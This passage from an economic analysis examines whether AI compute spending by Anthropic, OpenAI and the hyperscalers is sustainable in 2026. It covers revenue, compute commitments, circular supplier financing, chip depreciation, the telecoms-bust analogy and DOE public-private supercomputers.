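OpenAI's recent results fit the first premise. Its revenue grew by only 18% in the second quarter of 2026 and then by almost 50% in the third, to $10 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the recovery to demand for newer models and business products. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) also credits aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on AI agents, which carry out tasks for the user. Outsiders can't tell how much of the growth came from better models.

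A better model also doesn't always need a larger cluster. OpenAI released a giant model in early 2025 and withdrew it within months. It probably trained its much more successful reasoning model on a smaller cluster.

A larger cluster can raise revenue even if the product stays the same, because every answer uses computing time and a company with too few chips has to limit its customers. Anthropic seems to have been in this position in the third quarter of 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company bought computing under short-term contracts, although this "currently costs significantly more" than long-term capacity. Some of that capacity may have gone to research, but a company probably wouldn't pay such a premium if it had spare chips.

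### Revenue and losses at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic published its third-quarter results on 2 November 2026, in an updated filing for its stock market listing. OpenAI is not publicly traded and gave its figures privately to investors. The table uses numbers from Nolan and from Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
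|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth on the second quarter | 47% | almost 50% |
| Growth one quarter earlier | 144% | 18% |
| Revenue compared with a year before | 12 times | almost 3 times |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |

The adjusted operating margin is the profit or loss from running the business as a share of revenue, excluding items such as pay in shares. Part of Anthropic's lead in revenue comes from its accounting, which includes sales made through its cloud partners, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

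Under standard accounting rules, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. It attributed the loss mainly to the short-term computing, along with $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, it would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge for the rising value of its convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

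OpenAI's adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, so it spent about $20.9 billion to bring in $10 billion of revenue. Its costs rose by 24% in the quarter, half as fast as its revenue. If both rates continued, revenue would overtake costs in about a year. If revenue went back to growing by 18% a quarter while costs kept growing by 24%, revenue would never catch up.

Anthropic's growth had probably slowed more by September than the quarterly figure suggests. *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”* (赵, 2026) reports an estimate that its revenue grew by 3.4% to 6.6% a month in August and September, compared with about 33% a month from the end of 2025 to July. At the new pace, revenue would grow by 49% to 115% over a full year.

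Falling prices are one cause. According to Nolan, price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. Without them, growth would have been about 52%. 赵 also cites business spending data from the company Ramp showing that firms are using more AI but not spending more on it. If prices kept falling faster than use grew, better products would bring in less revenue, contrary to the second premise. That has not yet happened at either lab, and OpenAI's revenue grew fastest after it cut its prices.

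### Revenue compared with computing costs

The next table shows Anthropic's computing costs, using figures from 吕 (2026), *Anthropic更新招股书*. The 2025 amounts are calculated from the article's growth rates of 1,206% for revenue and 329% for computing costs.

| Anthropic | Revenue | Computing cost | Computing cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nine months of 2025 | $2.5 billion | $4.4 billion | 172% |
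| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.9 billion | 55% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% |

In 2025 Anthropic's revenue did not cover its computing bill, and investors paid the rest. A year later revenue covered the bill with over 40% of it left over. This is the best evidence so far that revenue can catch up with the cost of computing. But the share of revenue spent on computing stopped falling in the third quarter, when the additional cost of short-term computing was $5 billion by 吕's estimate.

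The evidence is less clear for the companies that build the clusters. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue was about $27 billion in the third quarter, up from roughly $5 billion a year earlier. Over the same period, quarterly capital spending at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft rose from about $114 billion to $210 billion. The two labs' revenue rose from about 4% of that spending to 13%, but the gap widened from about $110 billion to more than $180 billion.

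### How much revenue the investment needs

A rough calculation shows what customers would have to pay to justify one year of spending.

| Step | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI in 2026 | 75% of the nine largest cloud companies' $957 billion capex | $718 billion |
| Income the owners need after running costs | 30% of the purchase price each year for five years, a return of about 15% | $215 billion a year |
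| Rent they have to charge | Running costs take a quarter of the rent | $287 billion a year |
| What customers have to pay for AI products | Computing takes 58% of a developer's revenue, as at Anthropic | $495 billion a year |

The $495 billion covers only equipment bought in 2026. If the companies bought the same amount every year, they would soon have five years' purchases in use at once, and customers would have to pay about $2.5 trillion a year.

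In the third quarter, Anthropic and OpenAI had combined annualized revenue of about $108 billion. To reach $2.5 trillion in five years, that revenue would have to grow by about 87% a year, which is within the range implied by Anthropic's estimated growth in August and September. But few companies grow that fast for five years. The two labs also don't have to earn the full $2.5 trillion, since much of the world's AI capacity serves advertising and other uses. Buildings and power equipment last longer than five years, which lowers the revenue needed, while chips that lose their value sooner would raise it.

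The consulting firm Bain similarly estimates that AI will need revenue of $6 trillion a year by 2031 if infrastructure spending reaches $1.5 trillion a year, according to The National's *AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion by 2031* (2026). Quinn (2026) argues in Bain's *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI’s $6 Trillion Buildout* that higher productivity alone will not justify the investment and that AI will have to open up new sources of growth.

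A Columbia Business School model of the United States alone assumes nearly $9 trillion of investment from 2025 to 2032 and, after allowing for cancelled and smaller projects, 188 gigawatts of new capacity. Once mature, this capacity would need $3.55 trillion of yearly revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026). Bain's estimate, the Columbia model and the rough calculation above all give between three and four dollars of yearly revenue for each dollar of yearly investment.

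The research firm Gartner calculates that data centres need $8.5 trillion of revenue in total through 2030, but it expects no more than $3.6 trillion (Hong, 2026, *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*). Losses may not be as large as this shortfall, because companies have not yet spent much of the planned investment. If revenue falls behind, they can cancel later clusters, which would reduce the revenue they need. But if Gartner is right about revenue, current forecasts of investment are probably too high.

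### Paying before the revenue arrives

Anthropic's filing disclosed spending commitments of about $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. According to 吕, about $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months to September 2027 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. The $69.8 billion is slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate.

If the commitments made up Anthropic's whole computing bill, Anthropic would need about $120 billion of revenue in the year to September 2027 to keep that bill at 58% of revenue. Its revenue would have to grow by roughly 7% a month, just above the top of the range estimated for August and September. From September 2027 until the end of 2030, it would need average revenue of about $200 billion a year, three times its current rate.

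Investors are paying in advance for some of this growth. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That would cover its computing costs for two years at the third-quarter rate. Its suppliers had already invested in an earlier funding round, which included $15 billion from hyperscalers and investments from the memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix. Anthropic said these partners would help it expand its computing as demand grew.

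OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It has secured the first $11 billion, about as much as it lost in the third quarter. Investors therefore pay for clusters because they expect revenue, as the third premise requires, and their money covers more than half of OpenAI's spending. A government laboratory has no comparable prospect of revenue to sell to investors.

### The forecasts of 2018 and 2022

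Researchers have predicted before that AI would soon become too expensive. In May 2018, OpenAI showed that the computing used in the largest AI experiments had been doubling about every three and a half months, or roughly 11-fold a year. Two months later, Carey (2018) calculated in *Interpreting AI compute trends* how long anyone could afford this growth.

The largest experiment at the time was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play the board game Go, and Carey put its cost at about $10 million. The price of computing was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (A slip in the arithmetic makes these periods slightly too long, but it changes the resulting dates by only a few months.)

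Carey then set two limits on spending for a single experiment. A company could spend at most $20 billion, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, and would reach that limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could spend $200 billion and would reach that limit in five to six years. That is 1% of the country's economic output, the share the government spent at the peak of the Manhattan Project. Carey called these upper bounds and said the trend might end sooner. At about the same time, OpenAI's Greg Brockman told a congressional committee that he expected the trend to last another five years.

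Lohn and Musser (2022) repeated the exercise in *AI and Compute*, a January report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. They extended OpenAI's trend line and priced it at the rates Google charged for renting its AI chips. A model on the trend line would have cost over $450 million at the end of 2021. By May 2023 it would have cost about $13 billion, as much as the search for the Higgs boson, and by June 2026 more than US annual GDP. Even if computing per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would pass GDP by May 2027. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend had to break within two to three years, if it had not done so already. They also expected problems from chip shortages and the difficulty of coordinating so many processors.

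*AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) found that the trend had already ended, at about the time OpenAI published it. Figures in the two forecasts confirm this. Training AlphaGo Zero took about 1,860 petaflop/s-days (one is a million billion calculations a second for a whole day). GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3,640, less than twice as much. On OpenAI's trend line, the largest model would have taken 20,000 by then.

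Lohn and Musser thought GPT-3 probably cost about $4.6 million to train. That is about 0.02% of Carey's $20 billion limit, so a lack of money cannot explain why companies fell behind the trend.

Growth continued, but more slowly. Pilz and colleagues put the growth in computing used for the largest training runs at four to five times a year, and they cite an estimate that total training costs rose 2.4-fold a year. The leading machine's hardware cost $200 million in 2019 and $7 billion in 2025. The hyperscalers' capital spending dipped by 3% in 2023, when Lohn and Musser expected the trend to break, but by 2026 it was five times as high. OpenAI alone expected to spend $50 billion on computing that year. That is well above Carey's limit for a company, although his limit was for a single experiment and OpenAI's figure covers all its computing for the year.

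Carey, Lohn and Musser were right that 11-fold yearly growth could not last. Their argument limits how long spending can grow at a given rate, but it does not show that spending must then stop growing. Slower growth takes longer to reach the same limit. Pilz and colleagues project that the hardware for the leading machine of 2030 would cost $200 billion, as much as Carey thought the US government could spend on one experiment.

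### A higher ceiling for companies

The strongest objection to conclusion A is that companies also have a limit on their spending but haven't reached it yet. They can spend only what their businesses bring in plus what lenders and shareholders will give them, and all of that money comes from an economy of limited size. If the nine largest cloud companies kept doubling their capital spending every year, as they roughly did in 2026, they would spend over $30 trillion in 2031, about as much as the US economy now produces in a year. The doubling therefore has to end within a few years, regardless of what AI can do.

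Investors can refuse long before that. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief, according to Epoch AI. The fourth premise is true, but lenders and shareholders can refuse funding just as a legislature can. Governments also keep some control through permits, and some of Anthropic's contracts take effect only after regulators approve them.

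Still, the limit on the companies' spending rises much faster than the limit on an agency's. The operating cash flow of the five American hyperscalers has recently grown by about 23% a year, while the budget of the US Department of Energy's computing programme rose by 10% in five years. If the hyperscalers stopped using outside money and kept putting all their cash flow into equipment, their spending could eventually grow at close to 20% a year after inflation, just enough to count as fast growth. This assumes cash flow keeps rising at the same rate, which depends partly on how much rent the AI labs can pay.

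### Investing in steps

Epoch AI expects an outcome between endless growth and a crash, in which companies build a larger cluster and see what it earns before deciding on the next. A thousandfold expansion would cost too much if the returns disappointed, so investors would prefer to expand perhaps tenfold at a time.

Each step also takes longer than the last, because a larger expansion needs more than chips. Epoch AI estimates the lead time from planning an AI project to putting the new model into use.

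| What the developer has to do | Investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a chip factory greatly expanded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have an advanced chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

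Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase in computing investment adds about a year to lead times, on average. At the time, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing, and the total was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this until around 2035.

The delay is so long because the extra time accumulates. A 2.2-fold increase is about a third of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so each 2.2-fold step takes about four months longer than the one before. OpenAI needs a little over five of these steps to get from $15 billion to $1 trillion, which would take about five years at a constant pace and about nine with the added time. On this reconstruction, OpenAI's computing would still be growing by about a third each year at the end of the nine years, so Epoch AI's forecast of a slowdown is compatible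 with conclusion A.

Lead times may not lengthen as much as Epoch AI expects. It concedes that they could lengthen by as little as four months for each tenfold expansion. xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days, though such projects usually take one to two years. The predicted slowdown has not yet appeared. OpenAI expected to spend three times as much on computing in 2026 as in 2025, and the hyperscalers' capital spending has been growing faster.

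Anthropic is also committing money before it sees what each step earns. Only about $213.8 billion, or 24%, of its $895.4 billion in commitments comes with a right to withdraw or conditions that still have to be met, according to 吕. Long lead times give labs a reason to commit early, since a lab that wants computing in 2029 has to reserve it years ahead or risk paying the higher short-term price. Lead times may therefore delay new clusters less than Epoch AI expects, but leave the labs with larger bills if the revenue does not arrive.

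## The argument that dependence on investors makes spending fragile

Anthropic and OpenAI have signed up for far more computing than their present revenue could pay for, and the cloud companies are borrowing to build it. Conclusion B is that if the revenue they need comes late or never comes, spending on AI clusters can fall further than spending on supercomputers could.

In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* (2025), the investor David Cahn argued that only artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work) would justify the data centres then planned. He wondered how long financial markets would pay for companies to stockpile computing. The economist Servaas Storm went further in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, calling the boom a bubble. He wrote in late 2025 that only about 5% of ChatGPT's users paid for it and that cheap Chinese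 models would force prices down.

Their doubts about demand look much weaker now. Cahn put Anthropic's revenue at a little over $5 billion a year, and Anthropic now earns more than three times that in a quarter. Their worries about financing have held up better, and conclusion B depends mostly on those worries.

Storm also quotes the boom's defenders. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that demand is structural because computing is moving from general-purpose processors to AI chips, and software agents are creating new work for those chips. The asset manager BlackRock says that today's technology leaders have a "fundamental stability" that was missing in the late 1990s. Huang sells the chips and BlackRock sells funds that own the companies, but both arguments are serious. Spending could still fall even if both are right, because demand for internet capacity was also structural and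 kept growing while investment in that capacity collapsed.

### Expectations that change in weeks

Investors can change their minds about AI in an afternoon, while Congress sets an American laboratory's budget once a year and usually changes it by a few percent.

*Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes the afternoon of 8 October, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told investors its annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion. A few weeks before, a figure of about $70 billion had circulated, which investors had reached by scaling up OpenAI's number to match Anthropic's accounting. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, fell by 8% that day, and Oracle's fell by 6%. The timing doesn't prove that the report caused the falls, but none of the affected companies published anything about OpenAI that day.

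Larger falls followed in November. After the Democrats won the midterm elections early that month, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 5.5% in a day because investors worried that new governors would slow the construction of data centres, according to *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Ya Libnan. On 20 November the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 3.7% and the Nasdaq lost the last of its gains for the year (Associated Press, *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative*, 2026). Shares fell even though Anthropic had just completed its record share sale and Nvidia had reported strong earnings (Detrow, *Tech stocks end the week on a down note, despite Anthropic's mega-IPO*, 2026).

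A lower share price matters to a company that needs to sell shares. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has to raise $10 billion for a data centre. Its new investors get 9% of the enlarged company. If its value halves first, they get 17%, and the existing owners may prefer a smaller data centre. A company that pays from its own cash can ignore its share price for a while, so smaller firms are affected first. Reuters reported that higher interest rates had already limited how much these firms could raise.

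Those interest rates have little to do with AI. The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends sharply lower* (2026) reported that markets saw a 94% chance that the US central bank would raise rates in December, and the causes include energy prices and government debt. The AI boom may also be adding to its own costs. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says that AI investment increases the demand for capital, which may be pushing up real interest rates around the world.

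So far, none of this has visibly reduced spending. Share prices partly recovered within days of the November slump. Analysts raised their forecasts of capital spending that autumn, and Anthropic kept signing contracts. Its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft rose from $252.5 billion in late September (Reuters, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*) to $276.2 billion by early November (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Data centres take a year or more to build, and companies rarely abandon a half-finished one because of a bad month on the stock market. Expectations would have to stay low for several quarters before annual spending fell.

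### Two customers and $2.5 trillion

Contracted backlog is revenue that customers have signed for but the supplier has not yet earned. It is the usual answer to critics who say cloud companies are building merely in the hope that customers will come.

Alphabet, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon have a combined backlog of $2.5 trillion. S&P Global found in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI account for 40% of it, or at least $998 billion, as 金融界 reports. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), from the investors' newsletter AIStockWire, counts signed contracts for AI computing. It attributes $730 billion to OpenAI, $672 billion to Anthropic and $71 billion to Microsoft, the next largest buyer. The two labs' share is much higher in this count because it leaves out ordinary cloud business.

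Oracle is the most exposed. The AIStockWire count includes about $300 billion of Oracle's contracts, all with OpenAI. If OpenAI paid that sum over five years, it would owe Oracle $60 billion a year, but its total revenue in the third quarter of 2026 ran at an annual rate of $40 billion.

Having few customers is dangerous when those customers may become unable to pay. El Capitan has only one customer, but it is the US government, which can raise taxes and has never gone bankrupt. The two labs can pay only if their sales keep growing or investors keep supporting them, and an event that hurt one of them, such as a collapse in AI prices, would probably hurt the other too.

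Defenders reply that contracts bind the customer, and for Anthropic they mostly do. AIStockWire classifies $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft an agreed minimum whether or not it uses the machines, and it can leave only under narrow conditions, such as a serious breach that the supplier fails to fix. Its equipment leases connected with the chip designer Broadcom, worth about $161 billion, are nearly as strict. But Anthropic can cancel most of its agreement with xAI, worth up to $84.5 billion through 2029, with 90 days' notice, so the rental that made Colossus a source of income could end within three months. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms.

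Even a strict contract protects a supplier only if the customer can pay. Under US bankruptcy law, a failed company can usually reject contracts that neither side has completed, and the supplier then waits with other creditors for a share of what is left. Sean points out that Anthropic pays only as the cloud companies deliver capacity, so the cloud companies have to pay for land, chips and power connections before they know whether Anthropic can still pay them.

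Contracts help steady spending in the short run. A lab that has promised to pay for capacity in 2028 can't respond to a poor quarter by ordering less, and the cloud company can borrow against the promise. The contracts postpone a fall in spending, and the cloud company installs more equipment in the meantime. If the lab then fails, there is more excess capacity than there would have been without the contract.

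### Suppliers that finance their customers

Some of the money the labs will use to pay their suppliers comes from the suppliers. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) examined 14 deals of this kind made since 2023. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) puts the totals at about $300 billion of equity investment and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments.

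According to Reuters, AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, committed to buying up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and to supplying Anthropic with computing capacity worth more than $20 billion. For simplicity, suppose that AMD buys the full $5 billion of shares and Anthropic buys exactly $20 billion of computing.

1. AMD pays Anthropic $5 billion and receives shares. AMD records no expense, because it has exchanged one asset for another.
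2. Anthropic adds $15 billion from its customers or other investors and pays AMD $20 billion for computing.
3. AMD reports $20 billion of revenue, although only $15 billion has come from outside the two companies.

AMD could have cut its price to $15 billion instead. It would have received the same net cash but reported a quarter less revenue, and it would own no shares in Anthropic.

AMD's sales to Anthropic and the value of its Anthropic shares both depend on how well Anthropic does. If Anthropic bought only half the computing and its shares lost 80% of their value, AMD would miss $10 billion of expected sales and lose $4 billion on its investment. The IMF calls this "wrong-way risk" because the investment loses value just when the customer's payments are in doubt (Stan, 2026, *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*).

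Storm describes a different kind of deal, in which the chip supplier AMD gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy new shares, for 10% of AMD at a penny a share. OpenAI could sell these shares to help pay for chips, but if AMD's share price fell, they would raise much less and OpenAI could spend less.

Storm compares these deals with the late 1990s, when makers of telephone equipment lent money to the companies that bought it. Lucent, the largest American maker, agreed to lend up to $2 billion to a young carrier called Winstar, which went bankrupt in 2001 after Lucent stopped lending. An investment like AMD's in Anthropic is safer than Lucent's arrangement because shares, unlike loans, don't have to be repaid on a fixed date, so they cannot force the customer into default. The $650 billion of debt in the IMF's sample does carry that risk, particularly the roughly $320 billion that Stan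 says is owed by the weaker firms that received the investments.

The circular money is also too small to account for the labs' sales. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue exceeded the $15 billion hyperscalers put into its earlier funding round, and most of that revenue came from businesses that have no stake in its suppliers. In the IMF's sample, equity investments equal about a fifth of the promised revenue, so the rest has to come from customers, lenders or further investors.

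### How long a chip earns money

A company that buys a chip records the price as a cost spread over the years it expects to use the chip, and the yearly share is called depreciation. The largest cloud companies generally assume five to six years for their servers. Storm thinks three to five years is realistic, and that AI chips risk becoming obsolete within two or three because Nvidia releases a better generation every year.

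The table uses illustrative figures to show what the disagreement means for $100 billion of equipment that brings in $30 billion a year after running costs.

| Billions of dollars | Equipment lasts six years | Equipment lasts three years |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation per year | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| Profit or loss per year | +13.3 | −3.3 |
| Total income | 180 | 90 |
| Profit or loss over its whole life | +80 | −10 |

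If the company assumes the equipment will last six years but has to scrap it after three, it reports a profit of $13.3 billion in each of those three years, $40 billion in all. It then records a loss of $50 billion, the value of the equipment still on its books. Investors would have spent three years financing more clusters based on profits that did not exist.

Recent evidence supports the longer estimates of a chip's useful life. Nvidia began selling the H100 in 2022, and xAI filled the original Colossus with that chip in 2024. Two years later, when rental prices were rising, Anthropic was still willing to rent the whole site. But old chips earn well in a shortage because customers cannot get new ones. If supply caught up, the owners would have to compete with machines that do more work per unit of electricity, and the oldest chips would lose customers first.

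Because the hardware is short-lived, an owner also has to keep spending just to maintain its capacity. Computing per dollar improves by about 30% a year, so replacing the computing power of a $10 billion cluster costs about $2.7 billion after five years, or $4.6 billion if the chips last only three. Averaged over the years of use, that is about $0.5 billion a year with five-year chips and $1.5 billion a year with three-year chips, before any change in component prices.

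Government laboratories face obsolescence too, since they replace their leading machines every five or six years. Obsolescence makes AI spending more fragile than public spending only because so much borrowed money depends on the equipment. A company may still owe the money it borrowed to buy chips that have since lost their value, whereas a laboratory with an outdated machine still gets next year's appropriation.

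### The telecoms boom and bust

American telecommunications is the closest recent test of conclusion B. Congress opened the industry to more competition in 1996. Over the next four years, annual capital spending by its network companies roughly doubled, to around $120 billion, or a little over 1% of the economy. Spending then fell by about half in three years.

New long-distance carriers did much of the borrowing. They issued bonds to lay fibre across the country and under the oceans because they believed traffic was growing far faster than it was. Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. WorldCom filed in July, after an accounting fraud, with about $41 billion of debt. It was then the largest bankruptcy in American history.

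Companies with secure incomes cut their spending too. The local telephone companies still collected a monthly bill from nearly every household. SBC, one of the largest, remained profitable throughout but cut its capital spending by more than half between 2000 and 2003 because demand no longer justified more construction.

Most of the new fibre stayed dark, carrying no signals. By common estimates, carriers were using less than a tenth of the long-distance fibre in 2002. There were too many cables, and engineers had also learned to send many colours of light through one strand at once, which multiplied the capacity of the fibre already in the ground. Prices collapsed, and investors bought networks out of bankruptcy for a small fraction of what they had cost. Internet companies later made good use of them.

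As in that boom, suppliers are financing their customers, young companies owe large sums, and forecasters all assume that use will keep multiplying. The AI boom is also bigger and faster. Hyperscaler capital spending has increased fivefold in three years to $777 billion, equal to roughly 2.5% of the American economy, although some of it goes to data centres abroad and to ordinary cloud computing.

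The comparison with telecom carriers is weakest on demand, because carriers in 2002 had cables that nobody needed and AI companies in 2026 have more customers than they can serve. Anthropic scrambled for computing after demand for its coding and office tools surprised it, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. Reuters reports that Anthropic told prospective shareholders its growth would be "limited principally by the availability of compute". A company selling shares has a motive to write that, but the high prices Anthropic pays for short-term capacity support the claim.

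Even so, a shortage today is little evidence that there will be one in 2029, when many of the data centres now on order will be running. Fibre was also hard to buy in 2000, two years before the glut was plain to everyone. Better software could let each chip answer far more questions, just as extra colours of light let each fibre carry more data. At present, cheaper answers seem to lead people to ask for more of them, but use may not always keep rising as prices fall.

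Financing used to be another clear difference between the AI boom and the dot-com years. S&P Global's December study still draws that contrast, because companies have paid for the AI boom from operating cash flow, but that cash flow no longer covers the spending. The hyperscalers are financially much stronger than Global Crossing ever was, though each year of borrowing narrows that gap.

### What the official bodies are warning about

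Official concern has grown during 2026. In April the IMF warned that the largest technology companies might not earn enough to justify their share prices, which could damage confidence in the wider market. By October, it named an AI-led fall in share and bond prices as one of the three main risks. Vamvakidis and Wu recommend limits on borrowing in the AI industry, including rules on how much banks may lend to it. Such rules would slow the boom and leave less debt to unwind afterwards.

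The Bank of England's November report describes the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The bank expects the hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). It estimates that their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments total more than $4 trillion.

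The $4 trillion is about 13 times the net debt that analysts expect five of these companies to have in fiscal 2027, partly because net debt leaves out commitments such as future rent and guarantees. Much of the $4 trillion will never become a problem if AI revenue grows as planned. But a company in difficulty would have to meet those commitments before it bought new chips, so the $4 trillion is a better guide than net debt to how far spending could fall.

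The Bank for International Settlements based its conclusion on a model in which bigger AI investment races end in deeper busts. Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, said in November that trouble could come even if AI succeeds, because profits might arrive late (EconoTimes, *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability*, 2026). A borrower can't repay a loan due in 2028 with revenue that arrives in 2032. Bailey also credited AI investment with helping Britain's economy hold up better than expected.

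None of these institutions estimates the probability of a crash, and their job is to protect banks and markets. The Bank of England found that the autumn's falls in AI shares had little effect on other markets. That is reassuring about the financial system, but capital spending could halve without any bank failing.

### Slower growth or a smaller budget

More expensive borrowing and lower share prices would mainly slow the growth in spending, as long as the largest companies still pay for most of their equipment from their own cash flow. Oracle, xAI and CoreWeave would have to cut back sharply, but they make up a small part of total spending.

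Losing a major customer would be more likely to reduce the level of spending. If Anthropic and OpenAI both failed, and the $998 billion they owe had been due over seven years, the cloud companies would lose about $143 billion a year. That is around 7% of the hyperscalers' present revenue of nearly $2 trillion. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft could absorb that loss, as defenders of the boom say, but Oracle might not be able to.

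A company that can absorb a loss without harming its lenders may still cut its building programme. SBC absorbed the telecoms bust comfortably and still halved its capital spending. A hyperscaler with empty data centres would have the same reason to stop building. S&P Global expects capital spending in the S&P 500 to reach 206% of depreciation, the highest ratio since the 1980s, and the five hyperscalers account for a disproportionate share of that spending. Companies at that ratio could cut their spending by about half and still replace equipment as fast as it depreciates. Congress has not recently made a cut that large to the US Department of Energy's computing programme.

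Circular financing would make such a fall steeper and spread it to other companies. When a lab cuts its orders, its suppliers lose sales just as their investments in the lab lose value, so they have less to invest in other labs. Circular financing is unlikely to start a decline, though, because the deals work well for everyone involved as long as AI revenue keeps growing.

The installed machines would still work if their owners failed. A new owner who had paid 20 cents on the dollar for them could make a profit at very low prices. Users would keep their AI services, and researchers might get computing they could never afford before. But cheap second-hand capacity would give companies still building clusters a reason to build less, as it did for carriers after 2001.

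A glut of AI chips would shrink within a few years as the machines wore out or became too costly to run. Unused fibre could stay in the ground for decades until somebody needed it, and it discouraged new construction all that time. If people still wanted more AI once the chip glut had shrunk, spending would probably recover sooner than it did in telecommunications.

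## Machines paid for by governments and companies together

In October 2025 the US Department of Energy announced plans to build nine supercomputers with technology companies. For some of them, a company pays part of the cost and gets part of the computing time, so the size of the machine depends on both a public budget and a company's expectations. The announcements omitted how much the companies would pay, as Zhang reported in *DOE to Build Nine New Supercomputers at National Labs* (2025), and the laboratories' spokespeople gave no further details. Later documents provide some of the missing details for four of the machines.

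### Lux and Discovery

Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, is the only one of the four machines already running. AMD and the department both invested in it, and the laboratory operates it. It offers 3.5 million node-hours a year, where a node is one server with eight AI chips. According to the laboratory, half of that time goes to researchers in the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI. The laboratory sells the other half to users who want to keep their results private. AMD uses some of it to develop and test its products and offers some to partners.

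A partner has to buy at least 175,000 node-hours for six months, enough to keep 40 nodes busy day and night. The paid half comes to 875,000 node-hours in that time, so it has room for at most five such partners, and fewer once AMD takes its share.

Lockwood understands that AMD pays for its time at a rate that recovers Oak Ridge's costs. If so, Lux does not work like a commercial cluster even though half of it is for sale, because the payments help keep it running but leave no profit to put towards a bigger machine.

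Lux is also small by commercial standards. It has a little over 4,000 AI chips, while Colossus had 200,000 in March 2025. The department had planned to deploy Lux in early 2026, and Amir (2026) reported in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* that it was live in November.

Discovery, Oak Ridge's successor to Frontier, is much closer to an ordinary agency purchase. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025) presents only Lux as an example of the new model and places Discovery under the "traditional procurement model". Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) will build Discovery with AMD chips for delivery in 2028.

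Press reports at the time suggested that Lux and Discovery were both joint ventures. SiliconANGLE's *AMD, HPE to build two new supercomputers for the Energy Department* (2025) cited a Reuters report that the government would share the capacity of both machines with the companies. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Department of Energy and AMD cut a $1 billion deal* said that the companies would pay for all the hardware and software while Oak Ridge provided the site. The department's own account, which is better evidence, describes a shared investment in Lux but a competitive purchase of Discovery.

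### Solstice and Equinox

The department's partnership with Oracle and Nvidia is much larger. Solstice, at Argonne, is to have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and a smaller machine called Equinox is to have 10,000. A Blackwell chip is rated at a little over twice the speed of an H100, so Solstice would equal about 230,000 H100s. That is a sixth of what Epoch AI estimates for Colossus 2, but Solstice would still be the department's largest AI machine by far.

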